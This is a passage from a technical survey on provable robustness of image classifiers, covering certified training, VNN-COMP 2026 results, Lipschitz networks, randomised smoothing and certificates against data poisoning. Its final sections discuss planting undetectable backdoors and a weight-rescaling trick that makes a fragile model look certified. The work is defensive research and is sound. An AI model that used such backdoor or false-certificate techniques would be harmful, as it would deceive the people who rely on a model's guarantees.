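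Training with these bounds tends to lower accuracy. Interval bounds would put the tiny network's lowest output at 0.6, although it never falls below 0.8, and training would change the weights to correct a problem that does not exist. Training does not reward stability that the bounds cannot capture, so it favours simpler functions that fit the data less well.

Melis and colleagues report that training with linear bounds consistently works worse than training with intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter. One explanation is that the tighter bounds change abruptly as the weights change, which makes them hard to minimise. The best current methods mix the adversarial loss with the interval loss. The mixture is not a true upper bound, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training. Melis and colleagues replaced the adversarial part with a term that makes the network imitate an adversarially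 trained teacher. In one controlled comparison, matching the teacher's output scores gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching its internal features.

Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with a mixed loss and checked each on 10,000 test images, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results, four of which appear below. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

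| Images and ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

For changes of up to 8/255, the certified network's ordinary accuracy is about 38 points lower than that of the undefended CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench. This loss is roughly five times the average loss from adversarial training. Its certified accuracy is also less than half the leading network's accuracy under attack, though the leading network is far larger and was trained on many more images. Still, proving stability against changes of this size currently requires a much less accurate classifier.

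The wider network at 2/255 has lower certified accuracy than the ordinary one, possibly because the verifier left more of its images unresolved. If all the unresolved images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the ordinary one 72.62%. Kaulen concludes that verification time is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers that began in 2020, shows how much these methods have improved. The organisers run every verifier on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits for a set of related instances, called a benchmark, can total at most six hours.

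A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. A program that guesses gains points only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for counterexamples and may report a property as proved if it finds none. On a benchmark of image generators, it got 19 instances right and two wrong. Its total was negative, so it received a score of zero.

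The organisers scale the results so that the best program on each benchmark scores 100. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible score was 2,400. Thirteen programs took part, compared with seven that completed the previous competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won both times. It scored 2,344.0 in 2026, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6, NeuralSAT with 1,725.5 and NNV with 1,149.5. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Bak is one of several organisers who also enter programs, but the results and scoring scripts are public.

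The penalty for wrong answers decided third place. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 89.2% of the instances but had 86 answers marked wrong, so it scored zero on that benchmark. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

The table gives the results of the top three programs on eight benchmarks. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

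| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN's proofs + counterexamples | α,β-CROWN solved | Vibecheck solved | PyRAT solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters | 139 + 47 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers, 4,000 parameters | 418 + 662 | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 127 + 33 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet ResNet, 3.6 million parameters | 139 + 38 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
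| Certified-training networks | 27 + 11 | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| Vision transformers, 68,000–76,000 parameters | 123 + 0 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |
| VGG-16, 138 million parameters | 18 + 0 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Traffic signs, 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 0 + 36 | 80.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% |

These shares do not estimate how often verification succeeds on ordinary inputs. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, the proposers removed instances that were provable with basic linear bounds. The certified-training benchmark was designed to include images on which α,β-CROWN had timed out.

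Branching, or splitting a problem into cases, helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. SuperSimple, a baseline that tries an attack and then linear bounds without branching, proved 54 of the aircraft properties and 161 of the sentence properties, while α,β-CROWN, which branches, proved 139 and 418. On a malware classifier, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Some of these properties let the attacker alter a single pixel, and others all 150,528 pixel values. Small changes presumably leave most of VGG-16's units on one side of zero, so the verifier has few units to split. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of their instances. Transformers,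 the design behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU units.

Even these transformers are heavily simplified, with two or three layers and about 60% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacker may change each pixel value by only one step of 1/255. A program called ACT is credited with solving all 200 instances, but this result may not be reliable. The benchmark's proposers had removed most instances with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also had ten answers marked wrong on other benchmarks.

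### When a proof and a computer disagree

Verifiers have bugs. Eight of the thirteen verifiers had at least one answer marked wrong, although some of these errors were faulty counterexample files, not false proofs. Even α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, on a benchmark whose networks contain hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate checker can confirm.

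A harder problem is that verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, while computers round them. In the tiny network, "y is at least 0.8" is true in exact arithmetic. But the 32-bit number closest to 0.6 is about 0.60000002, which is slightly outside the allowed range for x₁. If x₁ has that value and x₂ is the 32-bit number closest to 0.4, a computer gets an output of about 0.79999995, which could be mistaken for a counterexample.

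Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits, as long as they were within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. One program could prove the property as written while another found a counterexample just outside the limits, and both answers would count as correct.

In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the limits exactly, and they recomputed the output with one fixed version of standard software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the program still received full points, but the organisers could not use its answer to penalise another program that had claimed a proof.

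This makes the scoring reproducible but does not eliminate rounding error, because the reference software also rounds. When an output is very close to the limit, the verdict may depend on the software version or the order in which a processor adds numbers. PyRAT's developers say its bounds allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A verifier that ignores rounding proves a statement about an idealised network, and the program people run may behave differently at the edge of the certified region.

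## Can a network be made stable by design?

A verifier has to work out how sensitive a finished network is, which can take too long for a large network. Researchers can instead limit the sensitivity in advance, either by restricting the network's layers so that none can magnify a change in its input, or by adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking a majority vote of the resulting classifications. Both methods put a known limit on how fast the scores can change, so the gap between the two highest scores, called the margin, gives a distance within which the classification cannot change.

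### From a margin to a certificate

The maximum rate of change is the Lipschitz constant, L. Suppose a classifier computes a list of scores, one per class, and a change of ℓ2 length t in the input moves that list by a distance of at most Lt. To change the classification, an attacker has to close the margin M. The most efficient way is to lower the highest score by M/2 and raise the runner-up by M/2, which moves the list by

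√((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2.

The attacker therefore needs an input change of length at least

M / (√2 · L),

and no smaller change can alter the classification. This certificate takes only one run of the network, because the scores already contain the margin.

Most networks without attention (discussed below) have some finite L, but ordinary training does nothing to keep it small, so a large margin is not evidence of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2, which vanishes after a change of about 0.07 in the direction where it falls fastest. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. By the formula, its margin is only 0.34, 30 times smaller than the ResNet's, yet its classification is provably stable over more than three times the distance at which the ResNet fails.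 The formula also implies that the ResNet's L is at least 100.

### Layers that cannot stretch

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on L for the whole network. If one layer magnifies a change by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they magnify it by at most 6. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the short proof in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The constant of a linear layer is the greatest factor by which its weight matrix W stretches any vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1.

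The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Fifty layers alternating in this way would give a bound of about 10¹⁵, which would make the resulting robustness certificates useless.

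Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, and then for any vector v

‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv = ‖v‖².

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Any number of orthogonal layers in a row also has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

The functions between the linear layers should preserve length too. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which can erase differences between inputs that the network needs for a large margin. Designers often use a function that sorts pairs of numbers by size instead, which preserves length. Brau and colleagues report that ReLU can also work if each layer adds its input back to its output. Networks of this kind can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a single output.

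Orthogonality is hard to maintain during training because an ordinary gradient step leaves W no longer orthogonal. A penalty in the loss keeps W only close to orthogonal. Many designs instead compute W from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, but they must repeat this computation throughout training.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, update W within the set of orthogonal matrices. They remove the part of each gradient step that would leave the set, then multiply W by an orthogonal matrix, the exponential of a small antisymmetric matrix A. For small steps, this exponential is very close to I + A + A²/2, where I is the identity matrix, so the update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. Small errors still build up, so *LipNeXt* replaces every W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data.

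Image networks also need to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually with convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the picture. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if exactly one weight is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the picture and possibly reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

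### Training for large margins

An ordinary network can double its margins by doubling the weights in its last layer, but this also doubles its Lipschitz constant L and leaves the certified radius unchanged. If L is fixed at 1, the network can increase its margins only by learning features that separate the classes more widely. Ordinary training does little to encourage this, so the certified radii may be correct but close to zero.

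The loss therefore has to reward margins. When L is 1, certifying a radius of ε requires a margin of √2·ε, or about 0.20 for the common radius of 36/255. One method subtracts this amount from the correct class's score before computing the loss, which penalizes the network unless the correct class leads by at least that much. Another, called GloRo, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, so an ordinary loss trains the network to score the correct class above it.

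The table gives the results of the largest LipNeXt networks. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 36 steps, or 1,296 values by one step each. The CIFAR networks have 512 million parameters and were trained partly on generated images. The TinyImageNet and ImageNet networks have 256 million and 2 billion parameters, respectively, and were trained without generated images.

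| Images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary accuracy is only about two points below that of the undefended network on RobustBench. The network certified against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 in the previous section reached just 57%, but those changes can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than twelve times the smallest radius in the table. Networks trained for larger radii lose much more accuracy. A separate ImageNet network that Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

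Making the networks larger helps only a little. Doubling the ImageNet network from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255 and by 1.3 points at a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 71.2% to 73.2% at 36/255 but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small data set, which fits the earlier evidence that data limits accuracy more than model size does.

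### Why attention does not fit

LipNeXt's layout is based partly on transformers, but it leaves out attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine the items in a sequence, such as words or image patches. For each item, attention computes a score against every item by multiplying their numbers together. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the items.

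These products make the sensitivity unbounded. For example, if three items are the single numbers 0, 100 and −100 and there are no learned weights, the first item's scores are all 0, so its attention weights are equal and its output is 0. Changing that item to 0.01 makes the scores roughly 0, 1 and −1 and the attention weights 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The output jumps to about 57.5, which is 5,750 times the change in the input. If the other two items are 1,000 and −1,000, a change of 0.001 moves the output to about 575, a magnification of 575,000, so no single constant bounds the sensitivity for every input. A finite constant exists if the items stay within a fixed range, but it can be far too large for useful certificates.

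Researchers have tried replacing the dot product with a squared distance or a measure of the angle between two items. The squared distance gives a finite constant, but the constant grows with the length of the sequence. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and say the altered versions are better suited to stabilising training.

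### Stability from random noise

Randomised smoothing does not restrict the network's layers. It starts with any base classifier f and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f is most likely to give for the noisy input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing this answer.

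Let p_A be the probability that f returns class A on a noisy copy of x, and let p_B be the highest probability of any other class. An attacker who moves x by a distance t moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by t. We know nothing else about f, so we have to assume the arrangement of classes that helps the attacker most. Moving the cloud reduces the probability of points at the back most sharply, so in the worst case f returns A only at the back. Class A then fills a half-space whose boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as before. After the move, the boundary is closer to the centre of the cloud by t, and the probability of A is

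Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ).

In the same way, the other class does best if it fills the front of the cloud, and its probability then rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + t/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + t/σ. Solving for t gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, and R is 1.16. No analysis could prove a larger radius from these two probabilities alone, because for any change longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed prediction changes.

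The principle is the same as for orthogonal layers. If we use Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability as its score, moving the input a distance t changes each score by at most t/σ. The noise therefore gives each score a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, however erratic f is. The gap between two scores changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives exactly R. The factor is 2 here, rather than the √2 of the earlier certificate, because the limit applies to each score separately and both can change at the full rate at once.

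More noise gives a larger certified radius for the same probabilities but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images to reduce the resulting loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, with noise of σ = 0.5, ordinary accuracy was 57% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 37%. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

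These 2019 results are well above LipNeXt's 22.4% certified and 41.0% ordinary accuracy at a radius of 1, although LipNeXt is a far larger network. The 2019 results come from a sample of 500 images, but the sampling error of about two points is much too small to explain the difference. Smoothing probably does better because it lets the base classifier use any layers and weights that improve accuracy.

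Later work improved smoothing by using a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies before an ordinary classifier labels them. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to remove Gaussian noise from pictures, so the classifier does not have to be retrained on noisy images. The proof makes no assumption about f, so it also holds when f is the denoiser and classifier together. A poor restoration can lower p_A and shrink the radius, but the certificate remains valid. The disadvantage is the extra computation, because the denoiser has to process every noisy copy.

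### The cost of sampling

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class, then 100,000 new copies to estimate its probability. They took a lower confidence limit for p_A and set p_B to 1 minus that limit. The radius in each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being too large.

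With fewer copies, the confidence limit is lower and so is the radius. If f returns class A on 99% of the copies and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.99 with 1,000 copies and nearly 1.15 with 100,000, compared with the ideal 1.16. Even if all the copies agree, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and only about 4.3σ with a million.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. At that speed, one card would take about 64 days to certify the standard test set of 50,000 images, so researchers usually certify a small sample. A Lipschitz network certifies an image in one run.

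Giving an answer without a certificate takes less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who cannot change the winning class may still be able to make the vote close enough that the program abstains.

The rate of false certificates from smoothing is easy to reduce. In the example above, lowering it to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies shortens the radius by only about 0.01. This weakens Hu and colleagues' argument that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because even a 0.1% rate is too high. Their other objection, the amount of computation smoothing needs, is harder to answer.

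### The dimensional barrier

The certificates in this section limit the ℓ2 length of a change, but an attacker may prefer to change every pixel slightly. A change of ε to each of d values has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R covers such changes only up to R/√d per value. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colours each, or 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. The radius of 1.16 therefore covers changes of only about 0.8/255 per value, which is less than one step in an ordinary image file.

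Using more noise is impractical. Certifying an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on such an image requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even with p_A at 0.99, σ would have to be about 5.2, so the typical noise in each value would be five times the range from black to white.

Three groups published evidence in 2020 that the difficulty with ℓ∞ attacks extends beyond Gaussian noise. Blum and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, any noise that protects against ℓ∞ changes must be large in each coordinate. Kumar and colleagues proved that the certified radius shrinks as the dimension grows for certain families of noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest result, which covers every noise distribution, including those that vary with the input. It shows that a method that uses only the probability of each class under noise cannot achieve useful certified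 accuracy for ℓ∞ changes larger than the order of 1/√d.

Cohen and colleagues had been more optimistic about large images. As with the enlarged digits of Shafahi and colleagues, doubling a picture's width and height lets the classifier tolerate twice as much noise, so the ℓ2 radius doubles and the guarantee per pixel stays the same. But *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) reports similar ℓ2 radii across data sets with different image sizes, so in practice the guarantee per pixel is smaller for larger images.

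The barrier applies only to methods that use class probabilities alone. *Double Sampling* uses additional information about the base classifier. It certifies an ℓ2 radius that grows in proportion to √d, which would cancel the loss, under certain assumptions about how the classifier behaves under noise. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites evidence that information about how the probabilities change near the input also enlarges the radius. But *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) finds that researchers have studied the theory of the problem in depth and done little to solve it.

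Lipschitz networks with ℓ2 certificates lose the same factor of √d when those certificates are converted to ℓ∞. For example, LipNeXt's ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet covers a change of about 0.7/255 to each value. However, the 2020 theorems are about smoothing and do not rule out a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant L for ℓ∞ changes. Its ℓ∞ certificate would be M/(2L).

### When the certifier is wrong

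Whether a certificate is correct also depends on the program that computes it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the published code for GloRo, the method with the extra "not certified" class, and found that it could issue false certificates (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*).

Tobler and his co-authors started with an ordinary network that had 98.45% accuracy on MNIST digits. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the network's outputs essentially unchanged. After enough repetitions, the program reported that the network was both correct and certified on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images, for changes of up to 1.58. But they found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could use this trick to publish a fragile model that appears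 robust.

The error arose because the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector before dividing by it, a common precaution against dividing by zero. This makes no difference for ordinary weights, but for very small ones it makes the estimate of L much too low. Tobler and colleagues found two other faults. If all the scores were equal, the program certified the answer at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. With extremely small weights, rounding reduced the estimate of L to 0, so the program certified everything.

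Another weakness is that the power method, a standard way to find the most a matrix can stretch a vector, gives too small an L when stopped early, which makes the certified radius too large. The method repeatedly applies the matrix to a random vector until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch, and its estimates approach the true value from below. Gram iteration, whose estimates approach from above, repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then undoes the repeated squaring.

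A matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 1 and the other by 0.9 has a spectral norm of 1. Starting from a vector halfway between the two axes, the power method estimates the norm as 0.951, 0.962 and 0.971 in its first three steps. Gram iteration gives 1.35, 1.13 and 1.05. Because it approaches the norm from above, a certifier that uses it can stop at any step and still be safe.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier that uses Gram iteration in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The specification is that if the program certifies an answer, no input within the given distance leads to a different one. The proof covers the code itself, so it rules out all of these faults, though it assumes a few standard facts about matrices. The program calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding.

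The extra assurance reduces certified accuracy only slightly. On an MNIST network, the new program certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

A greater limitation is that the program handles only plain ReLU networks without convolutions or added constants. Its CIFAR-10 network had 57.7% ordinary accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141, while LipNeXt reaches 81.7% at the same radius. The strongest certified networks therefore do not yet have a certifier with this level of proof.

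The proof also doesn't account for rounding errors in the network's own arithmetic, which affect the verifiers in the previous section too. These errors may matter more for LipNeXt, which saves time by training with low-precision numbers and approximate updates. Brau and colleagues warn that whether its constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. For example, if each of 32 blocks stretched its input by 0.1%, L could be as high as 1.03, and the stated radii could be about 3% too large.

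## Can guarantees cover corrupted training data?

Every certificate described so far applies to a network that has already been trained. If an attacker adds pictures of lorries labelled "ship" to the training data, the network may classify a lorry as a ship and still have a valid certificate for that answer. A guarantee against poisoning therefore has to cover training as well as prediction. It assumes a limit on how many training examples the attacker changes, rather than on how far an input moves.

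Write g(T, x) for the class that a model trained on the set T assigns to the input x. A poisoning certificate of size r for x is a proof that

g(U, x) = g(T, x) for every training set U that differs from T by at most r additions and removals.

The added examples may contain anything. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another. The defender does not need a clean training set to compute r. If the attacker made at most r changes to produce T, the clean set is one of the sets U, so the model gives the same answer it would have given without the attack.

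### Voting among separate models

Nobody can retrain a network on every possible corrupted version of its training set, and it is hard to trace how one example affects millions of weights. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids both problems by dividing the training set into k separate parts and training one model on each. The models vote, and the class with the most votes wins. An added or removed example belongs to only one part, so it can change only one vote.

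Suppose there are 250 models, of which 151 vote for "lorry", 60 for "ship" and 39 for other classes. The attacker does the most damage by changing a "lorry" vote to a "ship" vote, which narrows the lead by two. After 45 such changes, "lorry" still wins by 106 to 105, but a 46th could reverse the result. The certificate is half the lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. With 250 models it cannot exceed 125, even if they all agree. The proof assumes nothing about how the models learn, because it treats any model whose data changes as fully under the attacker's control.

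The part an example goes into must depend only on that example. If the defender assigned examples to parts in rotation, inserting one example would move every later example to a different part and could affect all the models. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder to choose the part. They also sort the images within each part and fix the random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.

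The certificate applies to any input, including one that carries a backdoor trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this stops a backdoor only if the trigger would not also fool models trained on clean data. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, cover both the poisoned training data and the trigger with one certificate. They adapt randomised smoothing by training on random samples of the data with added noise and by adding noise to the test input. Their certificate has separate limits for the number of poisoned examples, the change to each example and its label, and the change to the test input.

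### What the splitting costs

Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, so with 250 models, each learns CIFAR-10 from about 200 images instead of 50,000. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The median certificate is the number of additions and removals at which certified robust accuracy falls to 50%.

| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
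| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The method works well for digits because a model can learn them fairly well from 50 examples. On CIFAR-10, even 50 models are about 25 percentage points less accurate than the undefended network on RobustBench, though that network also has a better design. More models help only against larger attacks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reports that 50 models have a certified accuracy of 46.4% against 10 poisoned images and 19.4% against 20. With 250 models, certified accuracy is 44.3% against 10 poisoned images, 34.0% against 20, and 13.6% against 50,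 which is 0.1% of the training set.

Training takes little extra computation because each model trains on so little data. Levine and Feizi's 250 CIFAR-10 models take about two and a half hours in total to train on one graphics processor. But every prediction requires running all 250.

The results are far better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can learn visual features from all the images and only the labels have to be divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy with a median certificate of 392 changed labels. This guarantee is useful when the images are trustworthy but the people labelling them may not be.

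### Getting more from the same data

One later method, Finite Aggregation, improves the voting by dividing the data more finely and giving each piece to several models, which limits what an attacker can do with any one example. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy against 20 poisoned images from 34.0% to 37.6%, but it needed 4,000 models instead of 250.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes for losing classes. After the first vote, every model votes again for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher. In the example above, suppose 30 of the 39 other models prefer "lorry" to "ship". The second vote is then 181 to 69, and the certificate rises from 45 to 55. The higher certificate holds only if "lorry" would beat every other class by at least as much, because the attacker might bring a different class into the run-off. The second round raised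 certified accuracy by at most about four points. With more thoroughly trained base models, the method beat Finite Aggregation by as much as 27 points, so most of that gain presumably came from the better models.

Other researchers have analysed the models themselves instead of assuming that one bad example gives the attacker complete control. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) computes how many changed labels each model can withstand. When the base models are robust, splitting the data into a few large parts gives stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones, but the method covers only label changes and very wide networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the effect of poisoning on gradient-based training itself, so it doesn't need to split the data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks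 Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact answers for ordinary training, but it uses a type of optimisation that verifiers can usually run only on small networks.

### The lethal dose conjecture

All these methods tolerate only small amounts of poisoned data, and Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that this is partly unavoidable. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a certain input correctly. They conjecture that, with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If a task needs 1,000 examples and the training set has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 50.

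Intuitively, if a task takes at least n examples to learn and one example in n is poisoned, a sample of that minimum size will contain about one poisoned example on average. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture's scaling for three kinds of task. In the simplest, the learner can already sort the examples into k groups and only has to match labels to groups, which takes on the order of k examples. An attacker can swap the labels of two groups by altering about 2/k of the data, and the result looks exactly like clean data from a task where those labels are reversed. In another, the learner must memorise unrelated inputs, and in the third, the classes have Gaussian distributions.

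If the conjecture is true, voting is as good as any defence, up to a constant factor. Splitting N training examples into parts of n gives N/n models, and a clear majority among them gives a certificate proportional to N/n. The way to improve the certificate is then to find models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on a wider variety of altered copies of each image. At similar accuracy, certificates roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

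Nobody has proved the conjecture in general. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) proves the closest result, for two-class tasks that some classifier in the learner's hypothesis class solves perfectly. If the attacker controls a share η of the data, the lowest achievable error is proportional to ηd, where d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. Ordinary learning takes on the order of d examples, so this matches the conjecture's scaling. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) adds that the conjecture is about attacks on one chosen input. The conjecture may exaggerate the threat from an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy, because one set of poisoned examples must then work against many inputs.

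The conjecture also looks too pessimistic when labels are very noisy. Suppose an input has label A in 51% of examples and label B in 49%. Finding the more common label with 90% confidence takes about 4,100 examples, so N/n is about 240 for a training set of a million. But A leads by about 20,000 in such a set, so a simple count still picks A after an attacker adds nearly 20,000 examples labeled B. The discrepancy grows as the labels approach an even split, so no fixed constant can account for it. The conjecture is more plausible for tasks with nearly noise-free labels.

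### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Certificates based on voting protect a defender who trains the models. A company that buys a finished model has to trust the supplier, who could plant a backdoor directly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no efficient test can detect such a backdoor.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a supplier can plant a backdoor in any classifier such that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This is the paper's most general result, but it applies only to buyers who can run the model without seeing inside it. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if one-way functions exist.

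A stronger result holds even for buyers who have the complete model and its training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of model that compute random features of the input. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about general lattices are hard. The November 2026 attack described earlier applies to structured lattices instead. For the other kind, the proof assumes that no fast algorithm can find a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network. Neither proof covers how deep networks are normally trained, or shows that someone who can only poison data could plant such a backdoor. Goldwasser and Kim's team thought such an attack unlikely to be possible.

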